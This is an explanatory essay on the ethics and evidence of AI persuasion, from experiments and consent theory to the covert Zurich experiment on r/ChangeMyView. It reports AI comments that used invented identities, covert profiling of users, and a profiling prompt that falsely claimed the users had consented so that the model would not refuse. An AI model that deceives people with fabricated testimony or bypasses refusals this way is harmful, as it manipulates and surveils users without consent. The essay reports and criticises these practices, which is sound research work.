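# AI persuasion, consent and resistance: whether chatbots need permission to change minds, and what helps people resist

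## What persuasion, manipulation and consent mean, and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of conversational AI to change what people believe, want or do. The AI is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. A campaign might use a chatbot to win votes, a health service to help smokers quit, or a charity to raise money. Large randomised experiments leave little doubt that a few minutes of typed conversation with a chatbot can change people's opinions.

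The ethical question about AI persuasion is whether a system that sets out to change someone's mind needs that person's permission, and whether permission could ever excuse manipulating them. The empirical question is whether people resist persuasion better when they know they are talking to a machine, know it is trying to persuade them, or have first been prompted to think critically. The two questions can easily be confused because both involve what the person knows. But people can know about an attempt to persuade them without agreeing to it, and most experiments vary only what they know.

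### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is a deliberate attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Some definitions require the attempt to succeed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines persuasion as the process of altering someone's belief, position or opinion. Defining it as an attempt is better for questions of consent, because people may not have agreed to an attempt even if it fails.

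*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly as influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and evidence they can assess, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents the facts. It excludes coercion, because coercion works through threats or other incentives that a person cannot realistically refuse.

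Suppose a woman wants her elderly father to stop driving at night. If she raises the subject to try to change his mind, she is using some form of persuasion. If she shows him the optician's report and lets him question it, she is persuading him rationally. If she falsely tells him that the neighbours have complained, or makes a show of crying whenever he picks up the keys, she is manipulating him. If she threatens to make him leave her house if he drives after dark again, she is coercing him.

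Real conversations usually mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. A chatbot can likewise include nine true statistics and one invented one in a single reply, so it often makes more sense to ask whether a particular tactic was manipulative than whether the whole conversation was.

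Philosophers disagree about what makes a move manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into a few families:

- **Hidden influence.** Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation affects people in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Nagging and guilt trips are awkward for this view, since the target can usually see exactly what is going on.
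- **Bypassing reason.** Manipulation works without engaging the person's deliberation, as subliminal advertising would if it were as powerful as people imagine. Read strictly, this lets in hardly anything. Read loosely, it lets in dressing up for a job interview.
- **Trickery.** The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, an unwarranted emotion or a misplaced focus of attention, as Iago does with Othello. Peer pressure often involves no trick at all.
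- **Pressure.** Manipulation lies between rational persuasion and coercion on a scale of force. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote a standard history of informed consent, describe a physician who makes it clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug.

Most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way. Several, beginning with Joel Rudinow in 1978, define it as either deception or playing on a weakness, which covers the cases well but leaves unclear what those cases have in common.

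The choice between these accounts affects what disclosure can achieve. If manipulation is hidden by definition, then telling a person exactly what the chatbot is doing means it is no longer manipulation. If manipulation is defined as trickery or pressure, it may continue after disclosure, because a false statistic is still false and a guilt trip can still work on someone who recognizes it.

The word "deliberate" is harder to apply to AI. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a system may learn to manipulate without any designer wanting it to, by imitating human text or because manipulation gets better ratings in training. They would attribute intent to a system when its behaviour fits a reasoning or planning process aimed at some objective, but they concede that there is no agreed way to measure this. The problem hardly arises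 in the persuasion experiments, because the researchers write the instruction to persuade.

### Consent, and why awareness falls short of it

Consent is permission, and it is valid only if the person gives it freely, is competent to give it, has the relevant information, gives it for a specific act, and remains able to withdraw it. For example, a patient has not validly consented to a knee operation if she agreed under threat, was too sedated to follow the conversation, or had a surgeon who kept quiet about the risk of a permanently stiff leg. Valid consent to a knee operation does not cover a hip operation, and the patient can still withdraw it on the way to the operating theatre.

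Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This creates a circular problem when someone consents to being manipulated, which philosophers who defend such consent must resolve.

Informed consent requires awareness, but also a good deal more. When a fundraiser in a charity's jacket approaches a man waiting for a bus, he knows who she is, what she wants and roughly how she will try to get it, but he has not consented to any of it. (Philosophers disagree about whether she needs his permission.) Consent without awareness does not seem possible, because, as Carroll and colleagues argue, people cannot consent to an influence hidden from them.

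### How experiments measure persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) uses a similar design to most studies in the field. UK adults read a statement of political opinion, rated their agreement with it and related statements from 0 to 100, and wrote a few lines explaining their view. The researchers randomly assigned them either to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a set position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Some others read a fixed message instead. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

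Attitude change is a person's second rating minus the first. The persuasive effect is a different quantity, a comparison between groups:

effect = average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the control group

Random assignment makes it meaningful to subtract the control group's change from the persuasion group's. Chance alone decides who goes into which group, so the two groups start out alike on average, both in their opinions and in everything nobody measured. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the persuasion group's average score rises from 48 to 60 while the control group's rises from 48 to 51. The persuasion group's score rose by 12 points, but 3 of those would have happened anyway, so the effect is 9 points.

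Some of those 3 points might come from people having second thoughts as they write out their reasons. Slips in first answers also tend to even out the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This matters most when researchers look only at people who began strongly opposed, because some of them overstated their opposition the first time and will drift back towards the middle whatever anyone tells them. Chatting with a machine might itself shift some views. In the experiment for *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how language models influence users' opinions, six of the twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots. A quarter of the participants therefore talked to the chatbot about travel instead, so that the researchers could subtract the effect of chatting itself. Views can also drift away from the persuader's position, in which case the raw change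 understates the effect of persuasion.

Even a study with a control group can overstate persuasion, because people who sense what a researcher hopes to see may answer accordingly, while a control group that chatted about travel has no such cue. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers went back to participants five to ten months later. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable, which the researchers find hard to reconcile with people merely telling them what they wanted to hear. That seems right about the remaining 1.9 points, but the other 11 could have been either real changes of opinion that faded or politeness that wore off.

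Much of the research on resistance tries to establish whether some measure makes no difference, and an ordinary significance test is of limited use for this. It assesses how surprising the data would be if there were no difference at all. In a small study, even a sizeable observed difference may be unsurprising, so failing to find a significant one is weak evidence that there is none. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that there is a difference large enough to matter. The researcher first sets the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction.

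In the same 2026 experiments, when the researchers limited a chatbot to human typing speed and message length, its effect differed from that of coached elite debaters by 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from −1.7 to +1.6. Whether the two count as equally persuasive depends on the margin, the smallest difference judged in advance to matter. They count as equal if the margin is 2 points but not if it is 1 point, because the interval extends beyond 1 point in both directions.

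These measures all record what people say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether people signed a real petition under their own name and email address. In the second of its two experiments, conversation with a chatbot raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation was close to zero in the first experiment and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the second. A safeguard that protects people's opinions may therefore do little to protect their actions, and an experiment that only measures opinions on a 0 to 100 scale cannot show whether it does.

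### How large the effects are

The *Science* experiments are the largest on record, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, and they covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, and moved those who had initially disagreed 15.2 points. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated these shifts at 15.9 and 26.1 points. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

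The effect came mostly from information. Chatbots persuaded more when they made more checkable factual claims, while tailoring arguments to the individual added about half a point. This is partly good news for rational persuasion, but in the most persuasive conditions fact-checking rated 30 percent of the claims inaccurate, against 16 percent on average. Participants in the later contest with human experts also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The measured effect therefore includes people's responses both to evidence and to claims that only look like evidence.

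*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports smaller shifts. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100 (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025), and about a third of that increase remained a month later. In a companion experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. The most likely reason for the difference is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, while few had done so about psychedelics.

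The 2026 work is smaller but makes a tougher comparison. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved them 4.6 points more.

All these participants volunteered, but they were not all told the same things. The consent form in the *Science* experiments said that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model, which is less than saying that the model would argue for a side. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), but this did not make them immune to persuasion. Measuring how much the knowledge helped requires a comparison group without it, which later experiments on disclosure set out to provide.

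### Why effects outside the laboratory may be smaller

In a paid survey, the conversation is guaranteed to happen. Elsewhere, a person must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages. They also asked 12 specialists how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to a real advertisement on YouTube. The median guess was 14 percent, but the guesses ranged from 1 to 60 percent, so they are weak evidence for any particular figure and mainly show how uncertain the answer is.

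Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular cash payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and, at the end, had a single openly persuasive conversation about the same policy. The eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers spread), compared with 0.36 for the single conversation. Measured by the share of people who supported the policy, the shifts were about 1 percentage point for the secret persuasion and 21 for the conversation.

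This is partly because four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the subject. That can't be the full explanation, because the estimated effect on those who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068. Brevity also limits the effect, and the sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in stealth conversations, compared with 212 in open ones.

Participants recognised the open conversation as an attempt to persuade far more readily than the stealth one, yet the open conversation moved them ten times as much, so recognising an attempt is probably not enough to protect people from it. The difference doesn't show that hiding persuasion weakens it, because the two conditions also differed in length, focus and timing, and Velez and colleagues kept their stealth instructions deliberately mild.

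### Forewarning, persuasion knowledge and reactance

Forewarning means telling people that a persuasive message is coming, and it can help them resist. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo reported in 1977 that students who learned a few minutes ahead that they would hear a case against their own view spent the wait thinking of objections, and then agreed with the speaker less. They proposed that forewarning works through counterarguing, which means looking for flaws in a message or thinking of replies to it. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn pooled the research in 2003 and found that warnings generally reduced persuasion once the message had arrived. But when researchers measured attitudes after the warning and before the message, people had sometimes already moved towards the persuader's position, perhaps to avoid looking gullible later.

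In the contest with the debaters, a chatbot's reply averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the chatbots' long, fast replies may have left people less opportunity to object. But opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny usually fade faster, and the chatbots' effects did not fade faster than the debaters', so this explanation remains unproven.

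Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a broader theory in 1994. They argued that people build up "persuasion knowledge" over their lives, which is an understanding of what persuaders want and how they try to get it. Once people recognise a remark as a tactic, they interpret it differently, as they might when a car dealer compliments their taste. They can recognise the tactic and still be willing to buy the car. It is unclear whether a chatbot that people use for recipes and spreadsheets triggers this knowledge at all.

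Suspicion can also keep people from correcting their mistakes. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue against people's economic misconceptions and for the consensus among academic economists. People who perceived the chatbot as politically biased were harder to persuade. Researchers who measure only attitude change would count this as successful resistance, even though holding on to a misconception doesn't show better judgement.

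Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance holds that people who feel that someone is taking a choice away from them become motivated to take it back, often by doing or believing the opposite. If the theory is right, warning people that a chatbot is trying to change their minds could well increase their resistance. Asking their permission might reduce it, because people who have agreed to hear an argument, and can stop it at any time, have less reason to feel that their freedom is threatened.

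## The Reddit experiment: AI persuasion without the users' knowledge

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in a forum on the discussion site Reddit to test whether the comments could change people's minds. They told neither the users nor the forum's volunteer moderators. The users they targeted had publicly asked strangers to argue with them, so the case for treating an open invitation to be persuaded as consent to persuasion by a hidden AI should be strongest here.

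### The forum and the experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion that they accept may be flawed and ask others to argue against it. Kal Turnbull, a Scottish teenager, started the forum in 2013, and by 2025 it had about 3.8 million users. Posters must reply to challengers within three hours. If a comment leads them to reconsider or modify their view, they award its author a delta (∆, the mathematical symbol for change). The forum displays each member's total, and members regard deltas as an honour. The rules forbid bots and AI-written comments unless they are disclosed.

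The researchers, who have remained anonymous, described their method in a draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. It had six steps:

1. A language model with web search filtered out posts that called for knowledge of anything after December 2023, when the training data of the oldest model in the study ended.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them for topic and readability. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a profile of the poster. In the community-style condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.
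3. For the personalised condition, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. The models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model judged the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes and never less than 10.

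A member of the team read every comment before it was posted to check that it was not harmful. The team started with 34 accounts, but within two weeks 21 of them had received "shadow bans", which hide an account's posts from everyone else, according to a statement from the researchers reported in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The other 13 contributed about 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that averages 7,000. The researchers said no user ever suggested that the comments came from an AI. But Reddit told Research Live, for its report *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that its own systems had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward.

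### How much the delta rates show

The draft covers comments on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded every post that someone later deleted, which left 478.

| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, community style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Random assignment makes the three AI conditions comparable with each other. The personalised replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. There is therefore no good reason to think that the profiles helped, although press reports tended to present personalisation as the most persuasive method. The small difference fits the much larger *Science* experiments, in which tailoring added about half a point.

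The comparison with humans is weaker, because nobody randomly assigned posts to people or machines. People choose which posts to answer, and many write hastily. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, and the median length was 226 words, according to an analysis of a released archive in *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026). The experimenters tried to address this by comparing the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised AI had a higher delta rate than 99 percent of them, and than 98 percent of a more experienced group who had earned at least 30 deltas. The experimenters also report that the AI's speed in replying does not explain its advantage. So careless human commenters can't account for the whole gap, although the human rates came from a year of posts on any subject and the AI rates from a filtered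 set.

The discarded posts are a more serious problem because they made up 55 percent of the total. People who delete a post, or who lose it because they never engaged with the replies, are probably less likely to award a delta, so dropping their posts would raise the AI's rate. The researchers do not say whether they also dropped deleted posts from the human figures. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts. If they earned none on the others, the rate across all 1,061 posts was 6.6 percent. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports final totals of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7 percent. The AI probably still outperformed the average commenter, but perhaps by a factor of two or three rather than the three to six the researchers claimed.

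A delta is also a public gesture, and people may award one for a single good point, or out of courtesy to a stranger who made an effort, without changing their opinion. This applies to deltas for human comments too, so it doesn't obviously favour the AI, but it means the experiment measured something different from attitude change on a 0 to 100 scale. Nobody followed up with the posters later. When researchers followed up with participants after the 2026 contest between chatbots and debaters, most of the original effect had gone.

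### Invented identities

Many of the AI's arguments relied on invented personal experiences. According to *META*, the moderators' announcement to users (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the AI's false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder reports that the AI also posed as a former surrogate mother to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy.

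Such comments were common. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the 1,532 comments in the archive. It labelled 42.9 percent as claiming some demographic, professional or personal identity and 64.7 percent as appealing to first-hand experience, whereas a minority of human comments on the forum make any claim to authority. The researchers checked a sample of 100 identity labels and found no systematic errors. A language model has no first-hand experience of surrogacy or hospitals, so if the labels are roughly right, more than half the comments gave readers evidence that did not exist.

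The human reviewers did not stop this. The researchers said that none of their comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The reviewers may have been looking only for abuse or dangerous advice, and may have considered a false biography part of the method.

The instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The false claim was most likely meant to prevent the model from refusing, since commercial models often decline to profile private individuals. If so, whoever wrote the prompt understood that the profiling needed the users' consent to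 be acceptable.

### Complaint, warning and withdrawal

The researchers had submitted the Reddit experiment to a university ethics committee in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers then broke the forum's rule on AI and didn't tell participants about the experiment until it was over.

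The researchers nevertheless described the study as approved. Approval means less at Zurich than at many universities because the committee can advise on studies but cannot reject them, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). The moderators also allege that the researchers told the committee they would test arguments based on values, then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

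On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had finished, the researchers wrote to the moderators. They admitted and apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments, but maintained that the importance of the subject justified it. The moderators asked them not to publish and complained to the university. The committee replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator. It said it could not prevent publication and did not think suppression would be proportionate, because the findings were important and the risks minimal. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users what had happened.

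Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, without specifying them. Within days the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. They apologised to the forum on 6 May and promised not to do it again, according to an interview in Alabama Public Radio's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025). They also said they had permanently stopped using the data.

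It remained unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the study only afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, and first had to establish whether an investigation would concern the university or private individuals.

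Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI's comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed used for their study. The researchers who ran the experiment never published their own paper, and outsiders will probably never fully check the delta rates.

### What the posters had agreed to

The researchers told the moderators that the forum was an ethical setting for the experiment because "people ask for arguments against views they hold" there. This is the best point in their favour. A person who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked to be persuaded on a named subject by anyone willing to reply, and would have had no complaint if a human member had raised the same objections in good faith.

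But consent covers a specific act, and the forum's rules help define that act. A boxer agrees to be hit, but not with plaster hidden in his opponent's gloves. The posters had agreed to hear arguments from other members under rules that banned undisclosed AI. The experiment added an AI author, false identities, profiling and enrolment in research, and the argument against each is different.

The use of an undisclosed AI author is the hardest part to judge. An argument about teachers' pay is equally sound whoever wrote it, and a poster who learned something from it still learned it. But people who reply at length are giving time and candour to what they take to be another person, and the moderators say that people do not come to the forum to discuss their views with AI. Social media users more generally seem to agree. In a survey Straub describes in *Stop digital platforms treating people as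 lab rats*, nearly 40 percent valued transparency above any other feature of an online experiment, and many found the use of bots ethically troubling. The survey can't establish what these posters would have accepted. The forum's rule against undisclosed AI is better evidence, since it was a published condition of taking part.

The false identities are much easier to judge. When someone says that he was abused at 15, readers treat it as testimony and rightly give it more weight than a hypothetical example. Inventing such a story deceives them about the evidence, and counts as manipulation on any definition that includes trickery. The interviewer on Alabama Public Radio pointed out to the journalist Tom Bartlett that people lie about themselves on the internet all the time. Most posters presumably know this, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to be deceived.

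The researchers could defend the profiling by pointing out that the posts were public and that a human opponent might glance through someone's history before replying. They also said they had used only broad attributes and had taken steps to protect privacy. But reading a few old comments is very different from having a machine estimate a stranger's ethnicity and politics from 100 of them and pass the result to a persuader. Posters could hardly have anticipated that, much less agreed to it. The results also suggest that the profiling achieved almost nothing.

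Researchers need separate permission to study people. Even if a human had written every comment honestly, the researchers would still have been experimenting on people and recording their responses without giving them a chance to refuse or withdraw. Inviting others to argue is not the same as agreeing to be studied. Someone might happily debate immigration with a stranger on a train, but object if they later learned that the stranger was testing scripts on passengers.

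The experiment also affected members who had not invited anyone to change their minds but who read the AI's comments and replied to them. The moderators argue that such experiments "impact communities, not just individuals". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people, as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to require consultation with the community as well as individual consent. It is less clear whether the moderators' permission would have justified the experiment, since being able to refuse researchers access to the forum does not mean they can consent to deception on behalf of its members.

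### Whether the secrecy was necessary

The researchers' main defence was that "an unaware setting was necessary". People running a covert influence campaign do not warn their targets, and earlier studies had relied on volunteers who were often paid and knew they were being observed. The researchers argued that experiments with consent could not show how people behave when they don't suspect anyone is trying to persuade them. They added that the question's social importance outweighed the rule they had broken, and that their comments were a negligible share of the forum's traffic.

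Few of the researchers' critics claim that research must never deceive. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can sometimes justify deception, but that informed consent underpins respect for persons and that researchers should engage with the communities they study. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a cantonal research ethics commission in Switzerland, objected that the researchers had wilfully broken rules on which a community had built its trust. He also thought the science was dubious, which matters to the ethics because the researchers' defence depends on the value of their results. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that the experiment also wronged the groups the AI impersonated, and warned that companies use such scandals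 to justify restricting legitimate research.

A post from the Petrie-Flom Center (2015) at Harvard Law School makes a more general argument for experimenting without consent. It points out that companies and governments constantly impose untested practices on everyone, and that testing two versions on people without asking them is sometimes more ethical than imposing one on a hunch. The argument works when people will get one version or the other anyway. It does little to justify the Zurich study, because without the experiment these posters would not have encountered its bots.

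The forum was also an odd place to test the threat the researchers had in mind. Its users say they may be wrong and reward people who show them why, while the targets of a covert campaign have usually done neither. The setting seemed ethical to the researchers because people there ask for arguments, but that also makes it a poor guide to how hidden persuasion works on people who have not asked.

The moderators pointed to a way of testing AI persuasion without involving unwitting users. OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to evaluate how persuasive its models were, without posting anything there. This avoids the deception, but an evaluator can judge a reply persuasive without knowing whether it would have changed the original poster's mind.

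Experiments with volunteers can measure that directly, even when the material is risky. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the researchers had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories. Participants gave informed consent, knew they were talking to an AI and were told beforehand that the information might be inaccurate. Everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy received a structured correction before leaving. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested donations as well as opinions, and found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. That contest supports the Zurich researchers' broad conclusion that AI can out-persuade most people, and it included the controlled human comparison that the Reddit experiment lacked.

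None of this fully answers the researchers' point about awareness, which was partly right. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, open persuasion moved people far more than hidden persuasion did, so results from open experiments may not apply well to covert ones. But the people in that experiment had signed up to use a chatbot that its researchers had built. They did not know about the hidden persuasion, so their consent was incomplete, but they had at least agreed to take part in something. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, misinformation researchers cited by Swissinfo, accept this kind of compromise. In their view, researchers may disguise a study's exact purpose and explain it afterwards, provided that people know from the start that they are in a study.

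A similar design might have been possible on r/ChangeMyView. Researchers could have asked for volunteers who accepted that some replies over the following months might come from an AI, without saying which, just as patients in a drug trial accept that they may get a placebo. There would have been fewer participants, and they might have read more suspiciously for a while. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the team is glad to help researchers who approach it first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. The moderators also say they would have refused the experiment the Zurich team ran. If they had refused, the team would have had to recruit people elsewhere, at greater expense, as the researchers behind the eight-week experiment did.

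## Whether arguing with someone requires their consent

The people who posted on r/ChangeMyView had at least asked for an argument, but most people who open a chatbot want something else. Suppose a woman asks one for a beef stew recipe, and it adds several paragraphs arguing that she should stop eating meat. The paragraphs are accurate, nobody threatens her, and she can close the window whenever she likes, but nothing tells her why the chatbot raised the subject. This looks like rational persuasion, which philosophers often treat as the respectful alternative to manipulation. Whether the chatbot should still have asked first depends on how an argument affects the person who hears it.

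### Why an argument might need permission

Katharina Stevens and John Casey, in *Asking before Arguing?* (2025), begin with the best case they can find for requiring consent, which they call the "autonomy worry". By autonomy they mean a person's right to steer her life by her own assessment of her reasons. A surgeon who operates without permission violates this right, but someone who taps her on the shoulder usually does not. The worry runs as follows:

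1. People cannot choose their beliefs directly. A patient can run away from a surgeon, but she cannot simply decide to believe that the operation won't hurt.
2. To argue is to present something as a reason. Once the listener understands it, she has no direct control over what it does to her beliefs.
3. Beliefs shape people's actions, projects, relationships and sense of who they are, so steering one's beliefs is part of steering one's life.
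4. People can steer their beliefs only indirectly, by choosing what to read, whom to listen to and which questions to pursue.
5. An argument that arrives unannounced can take that choice away. Because beliefs are connected, a change in one may change many others, and the arguer cannot predict how far the changes will go.
6. Arguing with people unasked therefore always risks interfering with their self-government. Asking first removes the risk, because it lets them decide whether to engage.

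The first step, that people can't simply choose what to believe, is hard to dispute. Nobody could make themselves believe that Paris is in Spain, even for a large cash prize. Stevens and Casey accept that people have some influence over their beliefs, for example by choosing to read a philosophy paper.

The second step in Stevens and Casey's argument requires only that the listener does not choose the outcome. They describe arguments as exerting "force", which makes the step sound more alarming than it is, since people often hear good arguments without changing their minds. The arguer chooses the moment, the wording and the reasons, and the listener may have taken in the point before she notices that anyone is making one.

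The fourth step is the most contentious because it treats avoiding evidence as a way of governing oneself. Stevens and Casey give the example of someone who refuses to hear evidence of a partner's infidelity, because oppressive laws make it impossible to leave the partner. This person may have good reasons for not wanting to know. But if autonomy consists in responding to evidence, a friend who tells them anyway does not interfere with their autonomy, even if telling them is unkind.

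The cook in the recipe case chose the chatbot as a source of recipes, but it gave her a moral argument. Once she has read how a feedlot works, she cannot simply decide to find it unimportant. If the six steps are right, the chatbot should have asked for her consent before making the argument.

### The objection that all conversation would need consent

Stevens and Casey reject that conclusion. They point out that people constantly argue about whether to wear a coat or who should walk the dog, and would have to ask permission each time. This would be tedious, though moral requirements sometimes are. The more serious problem is that asking permission also influences people. From the question "May I give you a reason to stop eating meat?", the listener learns that such a reason exists, or at least that somebody thinks so, and this may already shift her opinion a little. Stories, opinions and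 displays of emotion affect beliefs too. If any risk to self-government requires consent, then all of these require it, and so does the request for consent. Everyone would have to stay silent, which would do far more harm than unwanted arguments do.

The objection defeats the sixth step as it stands. To rescue it, someone would have to show that arguing is riskier than talking in general. Stevens and Casey look for the difference in what they call the inference claim: a person who argues openly presents one thing as a reason for another. They assess its effect by treating risk as a product:

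risk = how severe the interference would be × how likely it is

The inference claim makes any interference more severe because it implies that a rational person would welcome the change of mind. If the listener agrees, her new belief becomes harder to dislodge. But the claim also makes interference less likely. Everyone who knows what an argument is knows that arguments can be bad, so recognising one prompts the listener to look for flaws or consult other sources. A story can change her mind without prompting her to do either. Stevens and Casey call the prompt a kind of "due notice", and conclude that people can ordinarily argue without asking because listeners can tell when they are hearing an argument.

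The formula doesn't prove this. If severity rises and likelihood falls, their product could rise or fall, and Stevens and Casey give little reason to think that the fall in likelihood is at least as large as the rise in severity. Notice may also help less than they suppose, since participants in the 2026 contest between chatbots and expert debaters were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Even if an argument prompts people to check it, they may have no way to do so on the spot.

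On the other hand, changing someone's mind is not in itself an interference. Someone who recognises an argument, weighs it and accepts it has still governed herself, so large persuasive effects are no evidence against the due-notice account. The objection about silence is also enough to rule out a general duty to ask, whatever the balance of risks.

### Where the notice fails

Stevens and Casey think that arguers should sometimes ask all the same, because the notice is only implicit and several things can defeat it.

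One way to weaken a listener's scrutiny is to put a disputed claim inside an explanation, because explaining why something is true assumes that it is true. Instead of arguing with the cook, the chatbot could write, "Since eating beef is so hard to justify, this version uses mushrooms." She is thinking about mushrooms, not the contested moral judgement that the sentence takes for granted. Even a fair argument can weaken scrutiny, for instance by citing an expert whom the listener's social circle admires.

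People also scrutinise arguments less when they already agree. If the cook feels guilty about meat, an argument against it strengthens a belief she was not questioning, and she may accept it without asking whether she wants that. Distress has a similar effect. Stevens and Casey imagine someone arguing with a friend about whether the friend's ageing mother should move into a retirement home. This is probably fine over a relaxed dinner. If the mother has just gone into hospital and anxious relatives are present, the friend may be too distressed to assess the argument.

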